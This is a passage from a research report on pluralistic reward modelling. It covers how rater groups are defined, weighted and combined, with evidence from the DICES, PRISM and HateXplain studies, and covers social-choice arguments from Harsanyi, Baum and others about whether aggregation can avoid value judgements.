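| Equal group weights | B | C |
| Max-min | B 91%, C 9% | A 50%, C 50% |

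Weighting groups by population share avoids the problem because each half gets 15% of the weight and the total stays the same. A developer who wants to give small groups extra protection has to decide which groups are entitled to it.

### Categories from a survey

The simplest way to define groups is with a demographic questionnaire, whose designers choose the categories. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe two collections of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. For the smaller one, they aimed to recruit 120 Americans, ten for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They acknowledge that these categories simplify the population, and say they chose them to make recruitment and analysis easier. Of the 104 raters they kept, 13 were multiracial and fitted none of the four ethnic groups.

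A language model can also define the groups. Wu and colleagues, who compared three weightings of demographic groups, fixed a list of attributes and used a language model to select the relevant ones for each survey question. The model also removed combinations it rated as unlikely, and their weight went to the remaining groups. Real people with an unusual combination of attributes could therefore end up with no weight.

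Broad categories can hide differences between the people in them. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed ratings from 252 people in the DICES project. Ethnicity and gender had little clear effect on their own but a strong effect together. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. Grouping all women together would average out these differences.

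Narrowing the categories soon leaves too few raters in each group. If a group has ten raters and they are evenly divided, the sampling error in the share who call a conversation unsafe is about 16 percentage points. Splitting the group further by gender leaves about five people in each half and raises the error to 22 points. Homan and colleagues' finding that education affects Indigenous raters differently is based on only ten people.

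The researchers also had four Middle Eastern or North African raters. To protect their anonymity, the researchers merged them with one rater who had chosen "Other" and two who had declined to give their ethnicity. They estimate that this group of seven was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. A developer who applied the max-min rule to these categories might protect the seven as a group, though they have little in common beyond being merged in the data.

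### From group averages to individuals

Average ratings differ between some demographic groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyses 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, on a five-point scale. After adjusting for which comments each person saw, Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, while women and men gave almost the same scores.

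Inferring one person's view from a group average is the ecological fallacy, which W. S. Robinson described in 1950. In an example from Homan and colleagues, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. About 16 of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, as did 9 of the 25 White raters. A model that assigned every rater their group's majority view would be wrong for about 7 Black raters and 9 White raters, a third of the total.

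Even if demographics are a poor guide to how individuals judge, the mix of raters recruited can change the majority verdict. If a pool had equal numbers of Black and White raters who judged at these rates, 53% would call the conversation unsafe. With nine White raters for every Black rater, only 39% would.

Researchers have measured how much of the variation in ratings is explained by demographics, but their percentages are shares of different totals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight collections of safety ratings. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained an average of 5.25% of the variation between raters, and 7.4% in the larger DICES collection. This measure covers only how severe each rater is overall, so it leaves out disagreements between equally severe raters who object to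 different things.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the total variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact. But that total includes differences between mild and dangerous requests, on which raters may agree, so traits would explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. The same caution applies to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error.

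People in the same demographic category may agree with each other no more than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of its data sets, women scored 0.110 with each other and 0.108 with everyone else. Raters aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less (0.089) than with people outside their age group (0.104).

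*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help once a model has learned from each person's ratings. The study used 5,002 raters from the toxicity dataset used in jury learning. One version of the model had extra components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Another had the same components but assigned raters to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones or over a model without groups.

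*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used five data sets, including the smaller DICES collection. Telling a language model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters it had seen in training, but made almost no difference for new ones. Most of the improvement came from raters with a unique combination of attributes, and predictions improved little for raters with a common one, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify individual raters.

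Demographics helped more in the toxicity predictions described earlier, where they cut the error by about 10% both for Fleisig and colleagues and in the groups-only version of jury learning. Some of that gain could come from recognising individuals, if the same people appear in the training and test data. The evidence supports using demographics as a weak clue to what someone thinks, but a group's reward model will often be wrong about its members.

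### Clusters found in the data

An algorithm can instead group people who give similar ratings, whatever their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's past judgements and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other judgements. These descriptions were more informative than demographics in four of the five data sets that had both. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology reveal a lot about a person's answers.

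To form clusters, the researchers started with 100 of these descriptions. An algorithm chose a small set that together gave the best predictions for all raters, then assigned each rater to one description. In the larger DICES collection, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information in raters' past judgements. They separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from those more sensitive to it.

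With four clusters, each cluster contained a similar mix of demographic groups. A developer who protected the worst-off ethnic group could therefore miss the main division among these raters. If half of every ethnic group were sensitive to offensive language, all the ethnic groups would have similar averages, and the max-min rule would give no priority to the sensitive half.

Clustering replaces the survey's categories with the researcher's choice of how many groups to look for. Sorensen and colleagues tried two, four and eight. Predictions improved as the number rose, so choosing by accuracy alone would lead to more and more clusters. The algorithm minimises the total error over all raters, and merging a small group into a larger one adds little to that total. If 60 raters hold one view, 35 another and 5 a third, a search for two clusters will usually group the five with one of the larger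 groups.

The type of data also limits which groups an algorithm can find. In the example at the start of this section, both halves of the minority rank C above B above A. If raters always choose the response they score higher, the two halves make identical choices, and no algorithm can separate them using comparisons alone. The max-min policy would then mostly give B. If a survey question about religion separated the halves, a developer who grouped raters by their answers would get the policy that never gives B. Ratings on a numerical scale could also reveal the division, as could repeated comparisons if raters sometimes change their choices.

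### Doing without groups

A developer could avoid choosing categories or a number of clusters by modelling every rater individually. Individual models also avoid the ecological fallacy when they have enough of each person's ratings. If the developer then averages over people, the result does not depend on where group boundaries are drawn. A pairwise calibrated ensemble needs no groups either, because it fits the overall split of raters on each pair of responses.

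With the max-min rule, however, modelling individuals makes each rater a group of one. In the split example, the policy still chooses A and C half the time each. Adding a single rater who scores B at 1 and the other two responses at 0 changes the policy to 17% A, 43% B and 39% C, whether the pool has a hundred people or a hundred thousand. Hiring or dismissing that one person would change the policy more than redrawing most group boundaries would.

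Models of individuals also need several judgements from each person, which can exclude most of the people who took part. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) modelled members of a Reddit forum who judge whether someone behaved badly in a dispute. The original data had 364,000 verdicts from 104,000 people. The researchers kept only people who had given more than five verdicts, which left 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people and excluded seven in eight. The excluded people may have had different views from the regulars, but a model of the remaining 13,000 could not show how.

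Some of the raters who remain will be inconsistent, and a developer can't identify them from their backgrounds. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to use demographic, psychological and behavioural traits to predict how often raters would contradict themselves, and found only very small effects. Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and topic. A rater might judge medical advice reliably but answer almost at random about politics, so the developer would need to test consistency separately for different subjects.

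Modelling individuals also raises a privacy problem. A person's past judgements can reveal their values, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want a system to infer them. They suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles, or using clusters to avoid keeping a profile of each person. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude from their 2023 experiment that collecting demographic details can be an unnecessary intrusion when the details don't improve predictions. But a developer who collects none cannot check whether older people or a religious minority are missing from the rater pool.

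Leaving out a group of raters can hide many of its objections. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants, using survey measures of how traditional or secular their people are and how far they value self-expression over economic and physical security. They then looked for items that a majority in only one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. In the larger DICES collection, whose raters live in the United States and India, they found 130 such items among 990 conversations. In 107 of these, only the more traditional, security-minded quadrant objected. Without that quadrant's raters, these conversations would have appeared safe in the data, and individual models of the other raters could not have corrected the error. The number of such items depends on the threshold, however. Across the data sets, about 10% of items qualified when the required probability was above 50%,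 but only about 3% did at 70%.

With individual modelling, developers therefore do not need to divide the pool of raters into groups, but they must still choose who is in it. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare that choice to designing a survey. They advise developers to define the target population and recruit with quotas, which require categories. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing recruitment by age, gender, ethnicity and cultural quadrant, but acknowledge that a quadrant can combine very different countries, such as those of Confucian Asia and Orthodox Europe. Developers still choose groups, but they do so when they recruit raters instead of when they combine scores. Outsiders can rarely examine that choice because the makers of major language models almost entirely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis cited by Xu and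 colleagues.

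## How much bias do the methods remove in practice, and how much depends on the weights?

Modelling raters separately makes predictions fairer to people who are in the rater pool but outnumbered. It does little to correct raters' errors, and outvoted judgements affect the result only if the aggregation rule gives them some influence. In the main experiment on the question, swapping one group of raters for another shifted a system's average behaviour by only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. But on a contested request, a small change in how raters are weighted can reverse the answer.

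### Raters who are outnumbered or missing

The best evidence that pluralistic reward models can correct rater bias comes from jury learning, which predicted Black raters' judgements almost as accurately as Asian raters'. The gains from MaxMin-RLHF were less certain.

Both methods need ratings from the group in question. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected judgements from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person judged five of 1,761 responses, so the 46 participants aged 60 or over judged at most 230 of them. At least 87% of the responses therefore had no rating from that age group. For those responses, a developer would have no older raters' judgements to give more weight, and a model of older raters would have to extrapolate from the few responses they rated.

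Wider recruitment narrows such gaps but does not close them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. All of them spoke English and did paid research tasks online, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Reweighting their judgements cannot add the views of someone who speaks only Bengali, except where English speakers happen to share them.

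### Errors, and habits that everyone shares

Error alone seems to cause a minority of disagreements between raters. In a position paper, Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public collections of comparisons. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the items, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The analysis can't count mistakes shared by all the raters of an item, because those look like agreement.

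Averaging, which pluralistic methods try to avoid, is a good way to reduce random error. In one of Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on a single rater's judgement of each response cut a language model's toxicity by 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the average judgement, from about three raters per response, cut it by 0.229. Both versions had one label per response, so the larger reduction probably came from averages being less noisy. A model of one person has fewer judgements to average, so it has to rely on what raters have in common.

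Neither averaging nor reweighting removes a habit that all raters share. Suppose each group u scores a response y on its merits and adds the same bonus for length:

score_u(y) = merit_u(y) + c × length(y)

If the weights w_u add up to 1, the weighted average is

sum over groups u of w_u × merit_u(y) + c × length(y)

If every group gives an answer the same bonus, the weighted average includes the whole bonus, whatever the weights. The max-min rule doesn't remove it either, because adding the same amount to every group's score raises the lowest score by that amount. If two groups would give a short answer 6 and 4 on its merits and a padded one 5 and 3, a shared two-point bonus raises the padded answer to 7 and 5, so it wins under every weighting and under max-min.

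Kirk and colleagues found signs of such habits when their participants rated answers from 21 language models. Longer answers scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to use 50 words or fewer. Answers that used numbered lists or ended with a question also scored higher. Refusals and reminders that an AI has no personal opinions scored lower. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The analysis also pooled all the participants, so it doesn't show that every group has these habits to the same degree.

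When groups share a habit, such as preferring longer answers, the correction has to come from outside their preferences, such as from checking facts or comparing answers of equal length. Someone also has to decide whether the habit is a bias, since a user may have good reasons to want a longer answer. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

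### Judgements lost to the majority

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether separate modelling recovers outvoted judgements. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

The test set had 950 disputed posts. For 405 of them (42.6%), the raters all agreed that the post was at least offensive but disagreed about whether it was hateful. The raters highlighted the words that led to their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, both raters highlighted more than half of the words that either one did. This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but the data can't show whether the differences come from culture or individual temperament.

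Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers. One learned only the majority label, and another learned the proportion of raters who chose each label, such as two-thirds "hate speech" and one-third "offensive". The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to produce a final classification.

| Result | Majority label | Proportions | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
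| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Verdict matches an outvoted rater, disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong, hateful–offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so the third classifier's lower score on disputed posts would not be a fault if it had followed the outvoted raters more often, but it hardly did. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs can remove minority views that the separate parts of the model have learned. They had no demographic data, so they could not select a jury instead. The experiment therefore tests separate modelling followed by equal weights, which recovered almost none of the minority views.

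The separate outputs did lower the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions. A platform could use that lower confidence to send contested posts to human moderators.

Ordinary reward models for chatbots also do worse where people disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when a request had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several.

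To improve the predictions, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge every training pair ten times. The more its verdicts favoured one response, the larger the margin by which the reward model was trained to score the preferred response higher. The correlation for requests with several correct answers rose to 0.63, a small gain in a test with 106 such pairs. The method adds one AI model's estimate of how divided people are, but it can't restore the judgements of the people who were outvoted.

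In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training that keeps only one winning answer loses other acceptable ones, even when the rater pool is diverse. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each approved by at least two participants. A system that kept only the top response would discard the other approved responses.

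The 79% figure could have arisen even if the approvals reflected no real points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each judgement had been random, with an independent 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons suggest that at least some approvals do reflect real points of view. Two participants, for instance, accepted a response about Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

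The single winner also served most participants well. Chua and colleagues' counts imply that it was acceptable in 286 of 321 cases, where a case is one participant judging one prompt's responses. In 6 of the other 35 cases, the participant rejected all three responses, and in the remaining 29 (9% of all cases), they rejected the winner but would have accepted another response. This share is probably higher for new users, because the same three people chose the winner and judged it. When people accept several answers, discarding one makes little difference to most of them, but it leaves those who accept only that answer without an acceptable one. Modelling those people separately would not help them if the system still gave everyone the same answer.

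### Changing the raters or changing the method

Ali and colleagues compared the effect of choosing different raters with the effects of technical choices. Their participants rated responses to prompts about gender for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used these ratings to train seven open language models, changing one design choice at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

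Most of the training used DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. The alternative was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a request and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The table gives the difference between the two options in each comparison, averaged over the seven models.

| Design choice | Options compared | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
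|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 0.035 | No clear difference |
| Raters | Liberals or conservatives | No clear difference | 0.049 |
| Raters | White or Black | No clear difference | 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 | Not tested |
| Disagreement | All ratings or majority label | 0.084 | Not tested |
| Training goal | Toxicity alone or both qualities | 0.084 | No clear difference |
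| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

Of these choices, the training method affected toxicity most, with about four times the effect of the raters' gender. It affected emotional awareness only slightly more than the raters' politics or race did, so the technical choices clearly outweigh the choice of raters only for toxicity. Switching the training algorithm still changed the models' behaviour at least as much as replacing every liberal rater with a conservative one, though few people would think of choosing an algorithm as a decision about values.

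One comparison between ways of handling disagreement showed a larger difference. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while keeping only the responses on which raters were unanimous cut it by 0.039. But raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the responses, so that version had far less data to learn from. Using majority labels cut toxicity by 0.158, but that version also had only about a third as many labels as the one with every rating.

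The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging produced as many labels as majority voting did and cut toxicity by 0.229. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so many of their majority labels may have been little better than one rater's opinion.

Ali and colleagues take these results as a reason to preserve disagreement. The experiment gives good reason to use all the information that raters provide, but little reason to model raters separately. The version that used every rating pooled the raters, and averaging their ratings did nearly as well even though it erased the disagreement.

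The comparisons between groups are also extreme, because they replace all of one group's ratings with the other's. Raising the share of women from 50% to 60% would probably change toxicity by much less than 0.035. The groups' judgements overlapped considerably. Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If half of the women gave a response at least a certain toxicity rating, about 45% of the men would too. Agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

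Which group's ratings produced the better model depends partly on how the models are scored. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 responses. But if men and women have different ideas of toxicity, a judge whose idea is closer to the women's will tend to find that the women's ratings produce a less toxic model.

### Which model wins when the judges change

Kirk and colleagues asked a related question in 2024 without training any models. Their participants held 8,011 conversations with the 21 language models, usually rating answers from four models in the first turn. The researchers drew random groups of participants, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. The models are now old, but the effect of changing the judges is still informative.

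Larger representative groups mostly made better choices than smaller ones. A group of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the whole US population than 100 representative Americans did. A group of 100 White people tended to make choices that were better for the population on average than the representative group's, but worse for people who were not White. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White group.

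No single model suited everyone. Even the most popular model in the United States was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Rankings also changed with location and subject. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and llama-7b fell seven places in Asia. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything. Chance also had a large effect, since random samples of 100 people spread their support fairly evenly over the top ten models.

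*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study, found a more stable winner. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns, and the researchers weighted the results to match census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure.

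Age still made a difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. A developer who counted only young Americans would therefore have ranked a different model first. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

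The two studies may differ partly because of what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations about values and controversies as well as ordinary ones. In Petrova and colleagues' study, 71.5% of the conversations requested information, and 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties. When few conversations involve conflicting values, an overall ranking can stay the same under many weightings and be of little use in deciding how a model should handle the conflicts that do arise.

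### When the weights decide the outcome

A simple calculation shows when two groups' weights can change a decision. Suppose the first group prefers response A to B by 60 percentage points (80% to 20%), and the second prefers B by 20 points (60% to 40%). If the first group's weight is w, A wins when

60 × w > 20 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be above 25%. A developer who is unsure whether the right weight is 50% or 70% can ignore the question, because A wins either way. If both groups prefer A, no weighting can make B win. Most decisions may be safe in this sense. Even the moderators' juries, which differed greatly from the rater pool, reversed only 13.6% of the pooled model's decisions.

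*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for any number of groups and language models. If one model beats or ties with every rival in every group, choosing it is optimal whatever the groups' weights, because a weighted average of its leads over a rival can't be negative if none of those leads is negative.

They also looked for disagreement between groups in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models, and grouped the voters by the language of their prompts. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. English speakers often disagreed with speakers of languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. Most pairs of models would show less conflict.

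Khalaf and colleagues then used a maximal lottery, which picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the pick more than half the time on average. With each language weighted by its share of the votes, the lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead sought the best worst-case result across all possible weights, the lottery split the probability among four models. On votes held out for testing, this second approach raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly for the best-served.

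One of their examples shows that a small change in the weights can greatly change the result. Among English speakers, the first of three models beats both of the others, and the second beats the third. Among Spanish speakers, the results are the same except that the third beats the first. Every win is by 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, the lottery always picks the first model. At 49%, it picks the first and third models 49.5% of the time each and the second 1% of the time. A survey of 1,000 users would estimate the English speakers' share with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 51% from 49%.

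## Can raters be combined without a value judgement?

When raters sincerely disagree about values, nobody has found a way to combine their judgements without deciding whose views count. Evidence can settle how much weight each rater should get on a factual question, and mathematics can rule out some weightings, but neither is enough to set the weights when people want different things.

Critics can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from this. The weak version of the relocation claim is that some choice about whose views count always remains. The strong version adds that pluralistic methods therefore gain nothing. The general arguments for the claim support only the weak version.

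### Three decisions that designers cannot avoid

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses designers who want an AI to follow society's ethical views instead of their own. Some of them think it unfair to impose their views on everyone else, and others would rather not think about ethics at all. Either way, they must make three decisions:

- **Standing:** whose views count.
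- **Measurement:** how to find out what those people's views are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the views.

For a reward model, standing covers who is hired as a rater and who is chosen as a juror. Measurement covers the questions raters answer, and aggregation covers the weights or the max-min rule.

How raters' values are measured can matter as much as how the raters are weighted. Seth Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers about how people ought to drive would save energy. Either could arguably reflect her true view. In the same way, a rater might choose flattering answers in comparisons but say in a survey that a chatbot should be frank. The developer would still have to choose which of the two to train on, however the raters were weighted.

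Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a vote, because someone has to set up the process for making them. Seth Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

In the earlier example of a country and its chatbot users, the majority group makes up 70% of the country but only 40% of the users. Suppose the developer holds a vote on which population should count, and people vote for whichever gives them their favourite response. If the whole country votes, 70% choose the country, because its shares select A. If only users vote, 60% choose the users, because their shares select C. Even if people voted on principle instead, the developer would still have had to decide whom to ask.

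### From weighing reasons to weighing people

Kevin Baum (a different person from Seth Baum) and Marija Slavkovik (2025) build on this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the reasons for and against an option, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements.

In their example, a platform must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph from the Vietnam War that shows a naked child. Removing the post respects norms that protect children but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it raises concerns about the child's dignity, but it preserves an important record, and the photograph is in the public domain. If the platform counts the points in favour of each option, keeping the post wins by two to one. If a single objection is enough to rule an option out, neither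 is acceptable.

If the platform asks raters instead of choosing between these methods, each rater weighs the reasons privately, but the platform still has to decide how much each rater's judgement counts. Suppose 60 raters would keep the post and 40 would remove it. With equal weights, the post stays. But if 25 of the 40 have had a private picture of themselves circulate online, and the platform counts each of them twice, removal wins by 65 to 60. To decide whether their experience earns them extra weight, the platform has to consider how much a person's dignity matters compared with the historical record, which is the question it had asked the raters to settle.

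Kevin Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation "merely relocates" moral aggregation, "often opaquely". The charge of opacity fits ordinary reward models well, since a rater's click doesn't record the reasons behind it. But the judgement that remains is different from the original one. A platform that rules on the photograph itself imposes its own view of that post, whereas a platform that decides to count raters equally adopts a rule for thousands of posts it hasn't seen, and will sometimes disagree with the results. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want its assumptions to be explicit and open to scrutiny and revision.

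### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

A proof might do better if it could derive the weights from principles everyone accepts. The best-known candidate is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Researchers often cite it to justify combining people's preferences in AI systems, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

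The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A policy is a lottery over responses. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes, with three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. This means that some set of scores for the outcomes reproduces the ranking when each lottery's value is its average score, weighted by probability.
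2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q, so does the overall ranking. If someone also strictly prefers p, then p ranks strictly higher overall.

Write U_i(p) for person i's average score under lottery p. If the conditions hold, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum,

W(p) = sum over people i of w_i × U_i(p)

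with every weight w_i above zero.

The conditions don't determine the weights. If everyone's average score is at least as high under p as under q, then any sum of those scores with positive weights is also at least as high under p. Every set of positive weights therefore satisfies all three conditions. In the A, B, C example, weights of 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70 all satisfy them but select A, B and C respectively.

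The sum can be written without weights by choosing the scale of each person's scores, but the weights are then built into the scales. Doubling someone's scores and halving their weight leaves the total unchanged. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's theorem through the weights. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

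Harsanyi called the conditions "value judgments of the second order", because they restrict the value judgements a person can make about society. He acknowledged that choosing the weights can still involve further value judgements, except to the extent that people's utilities can be compared on an objective basis.

The theorem rules out some methods, including max-min. In the example, max-min gives B a value of 0.5, C a value of 0, and the mixture of ten parts B to one part C a value of 0.55. Under expected utility theory, a mixture can't be better than both of its ingredients, so max-min breaks the second condition. The policy that max-min picks still maximises some weighted average, as shown earlier, but no fixed weights reproduce its whole ranking. A supporter of max-min can reject the condition, and Greaves notes that several critics have questioned whether an overall ranking must obey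 expected utility theory.

Harsanyi's conditions also create a problem for juries that change with the subject. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the same weights must apply in every situation. Suppose two groups are each the main target of one kind of comment, and the targeted group always gets 75% of the weight. A moderation rule for the first kind would raise the targeted group's satisfaction by 0.9 and lower the other group's by 1. It passes, because 0.75 × 0.9 exceeds 0.25 × 1. A similar rule for the second kind also passes, with the groups reversed. If both kinds are equally common, each group gains 0.9 and loses 1, so both groups end up worse off.

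Someone who wants to protect targeted groups could avoid this by keeping the weights fixed and recording how much each subject matters to people. A group would then have larger scores on the subjects that affect it most. But a form that caps every rating at 4 can't record these differences, so extra weight for the targeted group may be a reasonable substitute.

To determine the weights, Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add the condition that swapping two people's preferences must not change the result. They also limit which alternatives can affect the ranking. From these conditions they derive a specific rule that rescales each person's scores from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, then adds them up with equal weights.

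However, the rule has two versions, each of which relaxes a different condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One version sets the scale using only the available alternatives, and the other uses every conceivable alternative. Suppose a safety filter blocks response D, which the majority would score −1 and the minority 0. If only A, B and C count, A wins in the 70–30 population by 0.70 to 0.57 for B. If D counts as well, the majority's scores for A, B and C become 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and B wins by 0.71 to 0.70 for A.

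Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that shows why blocked or unavailable alternatives might matter. Four children would get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another, and a fifth child would die under the first option but live under the second. If the scale is based only on these two options, each child's preference counts as a full point and the first option wins four to one. Once the scale includes outcomes in which one of the other four dies, an extra toy hardly counts. This is a good argument for looking beyond the available options, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are conceivable.

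### What is a weight for?

Whether a weight is biased also depends on why the developer consulted raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, give evidence about a fact or a community's views, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Each role implies a different standard for the weights.

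| Raters' role | What makes a weight biased | What determines the right weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | It moves the model away from what the designers would choose | Agreement with the designers |
| Give evidence about a fact | It makes the answer less accurate | How reliable each rater is |
| Give evidence about a community's views | It misstates how common each view is | Each group's share of the community |
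| Hold authority as representatives | It gives people an unfair share of the decision | A moral argument about fair shares |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off when hiring contractors. By this standard, it doesn't matter if the raters are unlike the public, as long as they judge as the designers would. Each rater has a right weight only because the designers have already decided that their own judgement should prevail.

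On factual questions, accuracy can set the weights. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time and some laypeople who are right 60% of the time judge whether a dose is safe. If their errors are independent and both answers start out equally likely, the best weight for each rater is

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

This gives the pharmacist's judgement about 7.3 times the weight of a layperson's, without anyone having to decide whose opinion deserves respect. It therefore takes eight laypeople who agree with one another to outweigh the pharmacist.

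This is a limited exception to the relocation claim. The developer needs questions with known answers to measure accuracy, and must still decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. If eight laypeople call the dose safe and the pharmacist calls it unsafe, the chance that it is safe is about 57%, but a cautious developer would still warn the user.

Accuracy can also justify giving more weight to a minority. Coyne cites the argument that people in a particular social position can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. If so, a developer looking for harms needs a wide range of raters more than it needs a proportional sample. Fleisig and colleagues defended their focus on targeted groups partly for this reason.

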